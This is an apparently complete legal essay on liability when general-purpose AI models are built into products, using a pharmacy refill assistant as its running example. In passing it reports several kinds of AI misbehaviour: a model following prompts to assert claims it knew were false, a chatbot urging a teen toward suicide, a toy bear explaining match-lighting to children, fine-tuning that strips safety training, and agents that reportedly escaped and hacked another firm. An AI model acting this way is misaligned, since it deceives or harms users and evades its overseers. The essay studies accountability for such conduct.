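Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model declined to answer factual questions from memory less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts telling it to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. Integrators should take the second finding seriously because the model may not resist a badly written prompt. A plaintiff could also use that finding to show that the developer knew of this weakness.

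For healthcare, Anthropic reports results on HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers to health questions, and on a version for professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a HealthBench section. A software firm can't use either score to predict how often its refill assistant will miss a dangerous combination, because that depends on the records and instructions the firm supplies. The firm would have to measure the rate itself and repeat the test whenever it changed models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to a newer model, lists several ways that model behaves differently and gives advice on instructions customers wrote for earlier models.

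Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets out the rules on unsuitable uses and safeguards. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, and the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says it is partly meant to clarify the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health. Anthropic classes recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a medication as high-risk. Before anyone acts on such a recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. The patient must also be told clearly that AI produced it. An earlier notice, *Usage Policy Update*, limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses, but the current requirements apply to anyone who uses the products for a high-risk recommendation.

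These rules are useful, but they aren't quite warnings, because an integrator can learn from the policy that a pharmacist must review dose changes without learning what the model tends to get wrong.

### The refill case with and without a warning

There is little case law on patients injured by AI tools, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, so the analysis below applies the older doctrines by analogy.

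Suppose the developer's guide for health applications had told integrators to check every refill for drug interactions, and had explained that the model can't do this without the patient's record. Suppose the software firm had read the guide and left out the check. The developer would have warned its buyer about the specific danger, with good reason to expect compliance, because US pharmacies generally have a legal duty to screen prescriptions for interactions. The failure-to-warn claim against the developer would probably fail unless the patient could show that the developer knew or should have known about the firm's prompt. The guide would badly damage the software firm's defense, because the firm could no longer call the accident unforeseeable. The pharmacy chain's position would depend on whether the firm had passed the warning on.

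Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that product liability claims over generative AI often depend on how visible, timely and frequent a warning was, not just on whether it was in the terms of service. One sentence on page 180 of a system card would protect the developer much less than a notice shown when a customer registers a pharmacy application.

If the developer's documents did not mention drug interactions, the developer would argue that the danger was obvious. *Webb* allows a buyer's knowledge to replace a warning, but only as a narrow exception for a buyer who knew or should have known of the particular danger. The software firm surely knew that a model can't read a record it never receives. It may not have known that the model would complete a refill without asking about other medicines, which the developer could have discovered by testing.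 The firm's ignorance would be easier to excuse if the developer had advertised the model's medical ability. A developer that had never thought about refills would also struggle to prove that it actually relied on anyone to warn patients about them.

The patient would still have to show that a warning would have prevented the harm. A firm that wrote a prompt to keep pharmacists out of the process might also have ignored the guide. Some states help plaintiffs by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning.

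Anthropic's policy falls between these two versions. It doesn't mention drug interactions, and it exempts "carrying out a decision a person has already made" from the requirement for review. A software firm could reasonably conclude that a refill is exempt, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose. The patient's lawyers would reply that a new interaction requires a new decision, because the doctor may not have known about the other drug. If the exemption misled the firm, it would be stronger evidence against the developer than silence would be. An alternative warning would be easy to draft, such as one stating that the exemption doesn't cover a refill until someone has checked it against the patient's current medicines.

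### A warning does not replace a safer design

A clear warning doesn't excuse a hazard that a reasonable redesign would remove. The Restatement's commentary on section 2 requires the safer design when it is reasonable to adopt and a warning would leave a significant risk. In the invented refill figures, a $400,000 interaction check prevented 3 of the 4 serious injuries a year, each costing $500,000. Suppose the software firm instead displayed a notice that the assistant doesn't check for interactions, and the notice prevented one injury every two years. If the check would still catch three-quarters of the remaining 3.5 injuries a year, it would save about $1.3 million a year, more than three times its cost, so the notice would not make the design reasonable.

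This argument works against the developer only if a safer model was also worth its cost, which it wasn't on these figures.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

Warnings also lose their effect through repetition. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts from their prescribing software. Many of those overrides were sensible because the alerts were about trivial risks, but people who see many trivial alerts also learn to dismiss alerts without reading them.

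That range matters for the refill assistant. Suppose the interaction check only displayed an alert, which a pharmacist could dismiss. The check would cost more than it saved if pharmacists dismissed more than about 73% of the alerts that would have prevented an injury. A check that blocks the worst combinations until someone resolves them avoids this problem, so a plaintiff should propose a block rather than another alert.

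Experiments suggest that people who review AI output often follow it when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. These were experts doing their usual work, though nobody's health was at stake.

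Training people to use AI may not solve this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Both groups received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, but for one group the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnostic scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. Part of the gap reflects the loss of good advice, and the trial had no group working without AI to show how much, but the training did not make the doctors immune to the errors.

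### Reviewers who can't intervene

A usage policy that requires human review protects patients only if the reviewer can realistically catch a mistake. A pharmacist who sees the drug and dose but not the patient's other prescriptions will miss the same drug interactions the model misses. A pharmacist who has the full record but only twenty seconds per refill will also miss some, yet the pharmacy could still claim that a qualified person had approved every refill.

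The law professor Tschider warns that human reviewers may serve as liability shields, taking the blame for a system they couldn't control. Courts need not accept this. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash even though the driver was supposed to be watching the road. A developer that required meaningful review would have a good defence if the pharmacy secretly cut each review to twenty seconds. The defence would be much weaker if the developer had marketed the model as a way to process refills faster than any pharmacist could check them.

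### What the developer learns later

A seller's duty to warn may continue after the sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement's products volume, a seller must issue a later warning if a reasonable person in its position would do so. This applies when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify customers who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them effectively, and when the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. Not every state accepts the rule.

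Developers of hosted models would meet these conditions more easily than most manufacturers. A toaster maker may not know who owns its toasters, but a developer has an account for every integrator. It may also learn about misuse quickly. Anthropic has a team that monitors its products for violations of the policy and can warn, limit or suspend a customer. Its October update drew on patterns of misuse the company had seen over the previous year, mostly in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

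Suppose three pharmacies had reported missed drug interactions to the developer before the refill patient was injured. The developer could no longer assume that integrators understood the danger, and it could easily have emailed a warning to its other pharmacy customers. Failing to warn them would be stronger evidence of fault than the original gap in its documents. A rule based only on actual knowledge would give developers a reason not to look for problems, so there is good reason to also ask what they should have known.

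### Documentation duties in the European Union

In the United States, good documentation mostly helps a developer defend itself after an injury. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires it in advance, whether or not anyone is hurt. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains how the Act divides duties among firms. Under Article 53(1)(b), the maker of a general-purpose model must give firms that build it into their own systems information that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations under the Act.

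Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the tasks the model is meant to perform, the types of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy and the technical means of integration. It doesn't expressly require error rates for particular uses. A developer could therefore comply without telling the software firm how often the model overlooks drug interactions, unless that counted as a limitation the firm needed to understand.

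The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Models released under a free and open licence are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Teichmann reports criticism that the Act does not make clear how open a model must be to qualify for its lighter treatment.

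Firms further down the chain also have duties if the finished system is high-risk. The integrator must manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the integrator's instructions, arrange proper human oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The refill assistant might not be high-risk unless it counted as a medical device.

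The Act doesn't give the injured patient a claim for damages. The patient would have to sue under product-liability or national fault rules, and could use missing or misleading documentation as evidence. The six months of logs would often be more useful, because they could show what the assistant received and whether anyone reviewed its output.

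## When does the maker of a general-purpose model answer for another firm's product?

American courts have long used the component-part rule to decide who is liable when a sound part ends up in a dangerous product. It is the closest existing law for a developer whose model another firm has built into an application. The rule usually protects the part's supplier, though less reliably when the supplier helps to design the finished product.

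### The component-part rule

Section 5 of the Restatement's products volume makes a component supplier liable in two situations. In one, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. In the other, the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration makes that product defective, and that defect causes the harm. *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, quotes the section in full and argues that Florida should adopt it. The Tennessee Supreme Court had already adopted it in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries* (2001).

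Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a reprint of California's jury instruction, quotes the state's supreme court as saying that a component can have a manufacturing, design or warning defect. A developer that fails to tell integrators about a danger it knows of can therefore lose the rule's protection even if it had no part in making the finished product. Fischer (2002) gives a simpler example from an earlier Restatement, in which the supplier of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic is liable for the harm.

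Raw-material cases show the reason for the rule most clearly. DuPont sold Teflon, a plastic with hundreds of uses, to a Texas firm called Vitek, which made it into implants for the jaw joint. The implants broke down under the pressure of chewing, and the fragments damaged patients' bones. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. In 1996 the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled for DuPont, although DuPont had known what Vitek was making. The Teflon was sound as a plastic, and DuPont had not designed the implant.

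If DuPont had lost, every supplier of a multi-use material would have needed experts on every product that its customers might make. The Restatement's commentary, quoted in *The Buck Stops Here*, objects that suppliers would have to investigate manufacturers "over whom the supplier has no control". The firm that designs the implant can test it far more cheaply than its suppliers can. Suppliers can also stop selling, as some did to implant makers after these lawsuits. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to shield suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

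The rule can leave victims with nobody to sue, as happened when Vitek went bankrupt. *The Buck Stops Here* treats this as an ordinary risk of litigation, which is a rather brief answer given how badly patients' jaws were damaged. It gives more weight to the worry that suppliers will avoid learning what their customers do. Under its reading, a supplier can't rely on section 5 if it has inherently superior knowledge of the risks of a particular use, or if the finished product's maker is clearly ignorant of them.

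That limit could matter a lot for AI. DuPont knew more about Teflon than Vitek did, but an AI developer's advantage over its customer is probably larger, because the developer has run thousands of tests on its model and sees how its many other customers use it. The software firm in the refill case lacks that information, but it surely knew that the model would never see the patient's record.

### The refill case in three versions

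In the simplest version, the software firm buys access to the model on standard terms and builds the assistant alone. The model is sound and the developer took no part in the design, so the patient has no claim under either half of section 5, assuming the developer's warnings were adequate. *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a New Jersey case, is a close parallel. A metalworking firm made a tank to a customer's order, with holes for safety devices that nobody installed. An injured worker argued that the firm should have made sure the devices were installed or warned that they were missing, and lost. The model is much like that tank, because it would flag a drug interaction if it had the patient's record.

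In the second version, the developer's engineers help the software firm write the system prompt. Under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a component isn't substantial participation by itself, so answering questions about how the model handles long prompts wouldn't count. A supplier does participate substantially if it helps change the finished product's design to fit the component, or chooses the component that best meets the product's requirements. An engineer who added the line against referring customers to a pharmacist, to raise the share of completed refills, would have helped design the assistant.

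The patient would still have to connect that line to the injury. The developer would argue that the real defect was the missing interaction check, which its engineers had nothing to do with. Deleting the line might not have helped, because the model had no record showing that this refill was dangerous. The patient would need evidence that, without the line, the assistant would have asked about other medicines or suggested a pharmacist. Running the logged request again without the line might provide that evidence.

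A developer's lawyers might respond to this risk by forbidding engineers to look at customers' prompts, which would make applications less safe. The exception for advice reduces this problem, and keeping good notes would too. If the engineers had recommended an interaction check in writing and the software firm had refused, the engineers' involvement would help the developer more than it hurt.

The third version involves fine-tuning, meaning training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the examples are 5,000 old conversations in which pharmacy staff completed refills quickly, and the model learns from them to stop asking about other medicines. The original model was sound, but the fine-tuned one may not be, so the patient could argue that the component itself is defective.

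Who made that component depends on who did the training. If the software firm downloaded the weights and trained them on its own computers, the firm made the defective version. If the developer did the training to produce a refill model for this customer, the developer made it and designed a part for a designated use in the finished product. In the most common arrangement, the software firm chooses the examples and the developer's servers run the training automatically. The developer then resembles a workshop that cuts metal to a customer's drawing. The commentary doesn't treat building to a buyer's specifications as substantial participation by itself, but Fischer lists an exception for suppliers who know that the design is unreasonably dangerous. A developer that runs an automated service probably doesn't know this unless it screens the examples.

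### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

No court has applied section 5 to a developer after a trial. The nearest decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a lawsuit.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He mostly talked to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He quit the school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told a character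 he could "come home" to her right now, and the chatbot urged him to. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The companies argued that the app was a service and that its words were protected speech. Conway declined at that stage to hold that a language model's output is speech. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Garcia's complaints included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that stuttered, appeared to type and insisted they were real people. Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have done the harm, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the app's alleged defects. She also let the negligence and failure-to-warn claims continue.

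The claim against Google rested on the history of the model. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. The two men left and founded Character Technologies. Google supplied the company with cloud computing from May 2023, and in August 2024 it bought a licence to the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men.

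Conway ruled that if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. This should reassure laboratories that publish their research. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, that the model was first built at Google, and that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. Conway found these allegations sufficient at the pleading stage for both halves of section 5. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into what it wrote.

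The reasoning about chips is the weakest part. Conway contrasted Google with a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not substantially participated in designing the car. Renting out computers seems no closer to designing an app than that. If it were enough, every large cloud company would be a component maker for thousands of applications. The allegation that Google's engineers created the underlying model is much stronger, and a developer that sells access to its own model could hardly deny supplying a component.

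Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Conway relied on allegations that Google had researched the dangers of LaMDA internally and had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. In 2023, the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for assisting terrorists who used the same service as everyone else. A developer that sells standard access looks more like Twitter, while one that works closely with a customer looks more like Google as Garcia described it.

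Google denied all of this, saying that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit*, 2025). In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman is sceptical of the decision and suggests that the heartbreaking facts and the novelty of the technology had confused the judge.

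The component theory survived a motion to dismiss, but Garcia never had to prove it to a jury because the parties agreed to settle. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the agreement covered the founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

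### The teddy bear

DuPont can't take back Teflon once it has left the factory, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can stop supplying a customer at any time, as one did with a toymaker in November 2025.

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers at PIRG, an American consumer group, tested it and three other AI toys. The bear told the researchers where to find matches and how to light them, and it discussed sex in detail, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy said it would take the bear off the market for a safety audit, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. The bear was soon back, running on a platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese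 owner of TikTok, according to AFP.

The researchers did not report an injured child, but they did describe a deployment failure, since a model that can reasonably discuss sex or lighting matches with an adult is unsuitable for a toy without strict limits and a way to test them. Whether GPT-4o was sound depends partly on what FoloToy told it about the user. A model that knew it was talking to a small child and still explained how to light a match would violate any sensible specification.

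If a child had been burned, a court might have had to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to cut FoloToy off sooner. American tort law doesn't normally require one company to control another, and being able to prevent harm doesn't by itself create a duty. But component makers are usually spared because they have no control over their customers, and that reason is weaker here. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied in *Garcia*, a defendant owes a duty if it creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control it. A lawyer for the child would argue that OpenAI met both conditions.

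OpenAI's own statement might help that lawyer. The company said that its rules for protecting minors apply to every developer using its models and that "we monitor and enforce them", according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. Anyone who chooses to help has a duty of care, which could then extend to OpenAI's monitoring. Typically, the child's lawyer would also have to show that the careless monitoring increased the danger, that OpenAI took over a duty FoloToy owed, or that someone relied on the monitoring. Few parents read a model supplier's policies before they buy a bear, but FoloToy might have relied on OpenAI's monitoring instead of doing its own.

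A duty to act on actual knowledge seems easy to justify. Once PIRG had published its report, continuing to supply the model for an unchanged bear would have been hard to defend. It is harder to say how actively a developer should look for trouble. Suppose a developer has 100,000 business customers, of whom 200 have dangerous system prompts. If an automatic scan catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff would have to review 180 dangerous prompts and 998 harmless ones. At $30 a review, that is about $35,000, much less than the $500,000 cost assumed earlier for one serious injury. These figures are invented, but they suggest that cost alone is a poor excuse for not looking. The scan would find the instruction that kept refill patients away from pharmacists, but it would be much less likely to detect that an integrator had never connected a patient's record.

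Cutting off access can also cause harm. The bear came back with another company's model, which shows that a suspension may only move the danger to a less careful supplier. And if a developer suddenly suspended a refill assistant that served a million patients, some of them would go without medicine. A reasonable developer would often do better to give the software firm a few days to add a check, and switch the assistant off only if the firm refused or the danger was immediate.

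### Five factors and the question of modification

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, Botero Arcila (2025) draws on the same component cases to identify five considerations that could guide courts. They would apply to the refill assistant roughly as follows.

| Factor | In the refill case |
|---|---|
| Relative expertise | The developer knows how its model fails, and the pharmacy knows drug interactions. The software firm chose a business that needed both |
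| Stage at which safety measures are most efficient | Integration, where an interaction check prevents most injuries |
| Context of the deployment | Prescription drugs, where a mistake can kill |
| Whether the supplier should foresee the use and its risks | More likely if the developer marketed its model for healthcare |
| Each party's participation in the harmful outcome | High for the software firm, and low for the developer unless its engineers shaped the prompt |

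Most of these considerations point to the software firm, as section 5 does. The two approaches could differ when a developer stayed out of the design but foresaw the danger and could easily have prevented it. Section 5 normally protects the supplier of a sound part who stays out of the design. Botero Arcila's list treats participation as one consideration among several, so the developer might still be liable. That flexibility suits hosted models, but it makes outcomes harder to predict because courts must decide how much weight each factor deserves.

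A customer can also change a model so much that the customer should count as its maker. In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), which concerns the EU's AI Act and its new product liability law, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose a test that combines the amount of computing used for the modification with an assessment of whether it introduces or amplifies risk. Under their proposal, a substantial modification would transfer both the provider's responsibilities under the AI Act and the manufacturer's responsibilities under product liability law to the firm that made the change.

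The second part of their test is essential, because the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a modifier generally counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Suppose the original has 100 billion parameters and took 10^25 operations to train, and the software firm fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of pharmacy conversations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning uses about 6 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, some 55,000 times higher. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues (2023) did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

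Assessing the consequences of modifying a model is harder than counting the computing operations involved, and the firm may not discover the change in behaviour until someone is hurt. Hacker and Holweg recommend joint testing of the original and modified models, which would give a court results to compare.

### What the statutes say

Legislators have started to answer these questions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, offers state legislatures a model bill from July 2026, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

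| | EU Directive | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the maker | Whoever develops a product or puts its name on it, with separate liability for makers of defective components | Whoever designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system | The developer of the "frontier" model |
| When a modifier takes the maker's place or joins it | It makes a substantial change outside the maker's control, normally one the maker's risk assessment did not foresee and that alters or raises the danger | It deliberately changes the system's purpose or use in a way the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated | It materially changes the model in an unforeseeable way, and that change causes the harm |
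| System prompts and routine fine-tuning | Not mentioned by name | Not mentioned by name | Expressly not enough |
| Contracts that shift liability | Cannot limit the victim's claim | Cannot waive the victim's rights or unreasonably limit liability | Cannot make other firms reimburse the developer |

The Directive covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May moved the date by a day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The deadline for national laws is still 9 December. In August, by Reed Smith's count, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws, twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's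 *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a country writes the Directive into its own law, victims there generally can't use it to sue a private company.

Article 4 expressly counts software as a product and allows a component to be intangible. In the refill case, the software firm would be the manufacturer of the assistant. So would the pharmacy chain, if it presented the assistant as its own by putting its name on it. Article 8(1)(b) makes the developer liable as the maker of a component only if the model is defective and made the assistant defective. Even then, Article 11(1)(f) exempts the developer if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's maker. Where several companies are liable, Article 12 lets the victim collect the whole sum from any of them. The Directive also has its own single test of defect and rules that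 ease the burden of proof.

Unlike section 5, the Directive has no rule on substantial participation in a product's design, so the developer of a sound model would not be liable as a component maker even if its engineers wrote the dangerous line in the prompt. The patient could argue that the developer was one of the assistant's manufacturers because it had jointly developed the assistant. Otherwise the claim would rest on national fault law, which the Directive leaves in place. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier, but withdrew it. Members of the European Parliament now disagree about reviving such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Brando Benifei, who supports reviving them, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

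Under Article 8(2), a firm that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if it acts outside the original maker's control. Article 4(5) defines control to include modifications that the maker authorises or consents to. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service authorises it, so the refill model might remain within the developer's control even after the software firm's examples had ruined it. The developer's best defence would be Article 11(1)(f), on the ground that the defect came from the customer's instructions. If a firm instead fine-tunes weights it has downloaded, a court would have to decide whether a general licence to modify them amounts to consent. The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds a commercial product from such software is still liable for the product.

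The AI LEAD Act has only two roles, developer and deployer, but the refill case involves three companies. If the patient sues over the assistant, the software firm is the developer because it coded the application. The pharmacy chain is the deployer and can get itself dismissed if the software firm is in court and able to pay, and the chain didn't substantially modify or intentionally misuse the assistant. That result is workable, although it would spare a chain that had carelessly left out its own checks. If a court instead treats the model as the product, the software firm becomes a deployer. Its prompt would not be a substantial modification if the model's maker had expected customers to write prompts, so the firm could be dismissed, and the patient would be left suing only a company whose model was sound. The patient's lawyers should therefore describe the assistant as the product, which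 is possible under the bill because its definition of an AI system includes applications.

The bill would help more when the model misbehaves. It defines a product's design to include unexpected skills or behaviours, so a developer couldn't argue that nobody had designed them. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. An American toy company that used a foreign model in its toy bears would have a strong reason to check the model.

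The Future of Life Institute's bill goes furthest in keeping responsibility with the developer. It covers models that can work across several domains and could cause death or serious injury without meaningful human control. Developers would have to prove that a customer's alteration was substantial and had caused the harm. The institute's reason is that developers have nearly exclusive access to the training data, test results and controls, and routinely use contracts to shift liability to firms that can do little to test the model.

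That reasoning is persuasive for a hidden flaw in the weights but much less so for the refill case, where only the software firm could have connected the patient's record. Under the bill, a court must find the model defective before the developer has to pay. But the court would consider whether people could realistically intervene, whether the developer monitored how customers used the model, and whether those customers could use its documentation. A model that is sound by its published error rates could be found defective on those grounds. The developer of the refill model might then be liable for failing to notice a prompt that section 5 would normally treat as the software firm's responsibility.

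The ban on indemnities could also produce odd results, because a software firm couldn't validly promise to reimburse the developer even for harm caused mostly by the firm's own careless prompt. The developer would have to ask a court to order a contribution based on each company's share in causing the harm, and would bear the loss itself if the software firm had no money.

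## Where does the product analogy break down for general-purpose models?

Product liability developed around companies that design an article for a known use, sell it to a consumer and then lose control of it. A general-purpose model fits none of those assumptions well. European Union law treats software as a product, but in most American states judges still have to decide whether it is one.

### Is a model a product?

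Andrew Ameer was driving for Lyft in St. Louis in September 2020 when, according to his mother's lawsuit, a minor who had helped order the ride under a false name shot him dead in a carjacking. She blamed the Lyft app for lacking basic checks on passengers' identity and age. A trial judge dismissed her product claims, ruling that she hadn't shown the app was a product. In *Ameer v. Lyft, Inc* (2025), the Missouri Court of Appeals reinstated them. It found that the app had features of both a service and a tangible product, and that Lyft, as its designer, was in the best position to control the risk. One appeals judge dissented in part, and the ruling only allows the case to continue.

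Courts have split even over the same kind of app. In 2023 a federal judge in California, handling social media cases from across the country, asked whether each alleged defect, such as endless feeds or missing time limits, had a counterpart in tangible goods, and let design claims go ahead. The same year, Judge Kuhl, in the state court, rejected strict product liability for social media platforms. In Sharkey's account of the state ruling, each user experiences the common algorithm differently, while product liability assumes "a static thing". That objection is even stronger for a general-purpose model, since no two conversations with it are alike.

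Sharkey replies that the underlying code is the same for everyone. She argues that courts should ask whether the reasons for product liability, chiefly mass production and the risk of widespread harm, apply. Under this approach, ChatGPT resembles off-the-shelf software, while an agent trained on one law firm's documents to copy its style is more like a service.

Under that distinction, if the software firm in the refill case built the assistant to order for a single pharmacy chain, the sound model would be a product and the dangerous assistant would be a service. The patient would then have a product claim only against the model's developer, even though it had made no mistake. Sharkey also suggests avoiding this problem by asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That was the software firm, regardless of how many customers it had.

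Segura and Lanphear, two product-liability defence lawyers who surveyed the decisions in July 2025, knew of no court that had settled the question with the full evidence before it. They also describe an Ohio case that shows how much the product label can matter. Uber agreed that its app was not a product, but argued that Ohio's product liability statute had still abolished the negligence claim over the app's design. If that were right, the injured person would have neither a product liability claim nor a negligence claim over the design. A federal judge asked the Ohio Supreme Court to decide.

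### Harm without a sale

Even if a model is a product, product law covers only companies that sell or otherwise distribute it. Ramakrishnan lists several ways a model can injure people without any sale. An insider may steal badly protected weights and use them in an attack. A developer may lend a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security. Or a developer may use a model only inside the company. In his example, an unreleased model that promotes the company's chatbots on message boards confirms a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The case of the OpenAI agents that reportedly escaped in July 2026 and hacked another company would also fall outside product law.

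Open-weight releases are harder to classify. The Restatement counts a company as a distributor if it gives products away to promote some other business, so a cloud provider that releases weights for free to attract customers may be covered. A university that publishes weights for research almost certainly isn't.

Courts could extend product liability to free releases with no commercial motive, as they long ago extended it from sales to leases. Ramakrishnan objects that product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who put the model into a free app would then also be liable for its defects. Negligence avoids this problem because the duty of care depends on creating a foreseeable risk and doesn't require a sale.

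The same question arises for a firm that runs a chatbot for its own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia heard a small claim from Jake Moffatt, who had booked a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly suggested that customers could apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. According to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, the tribunal held that Air Canada owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation.

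Moffatt sued only the airline, and the claim was about the airline's own conduct, so nobody had to establish whether the model was sound or the chatbot was a product. The Canadian small-claims decision doesn't bind American courts, but it is a useful guide to the refill case. The pharmacy chain in that case could argue that it sells medicines and merely uses the assistant. The patient might answer that the chain provides the assistant to promote those sales, and so distributes it under the Restatement. Even without winning that argument, the patient could sue the chain for running an assistant that it had never tested for drug interactions.

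### A product with countless uses

The risk-utility test is harder to apply when one design serves many purposes. Suppose people use a model only to write letters and ask about medicines, with these invented figures for a year.

| | Letters | Medicine questions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Benefit per use | $0.50 | $2.00 | |
| Total benefit | $5,000,000 | $200,000 | $5,200,000 |
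| Expected cost of injuries | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Net result | +$5,000,000 | −$300,000 | +$4,700,000 |

A jury that compared the model's total benefits with its total risks would find the benefits more than ten times larger. Because those totals include the letters, they would not show that the model does more harm than good when people ask it about medicines.

The best reply is that jurors should compare the model with a specific alternative. Suppose the alternative always asks what other medicines the user takes, which prevents $400,000 of the injuries and costs users $50,000 in time. Both versions write the same letters, so the value of the letters doesn't affect the comparison. The alternative saves a net $350,000, so the original is defective.

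This reply works only if the change doesn't affect the letters. Retraining a model often affects more than the behaviour it targets. If the retrained model also became more hesitant, and each letter lost 3.5 cents in value, the loss would be $350,000 and the gain would disappear. Whether the model was defective for people asking about medicines would then depend on how well it wrote letters. A real model has thousands of uses, many unknown to the developer, and an expert witness would have to estimate the side effects across all of them.

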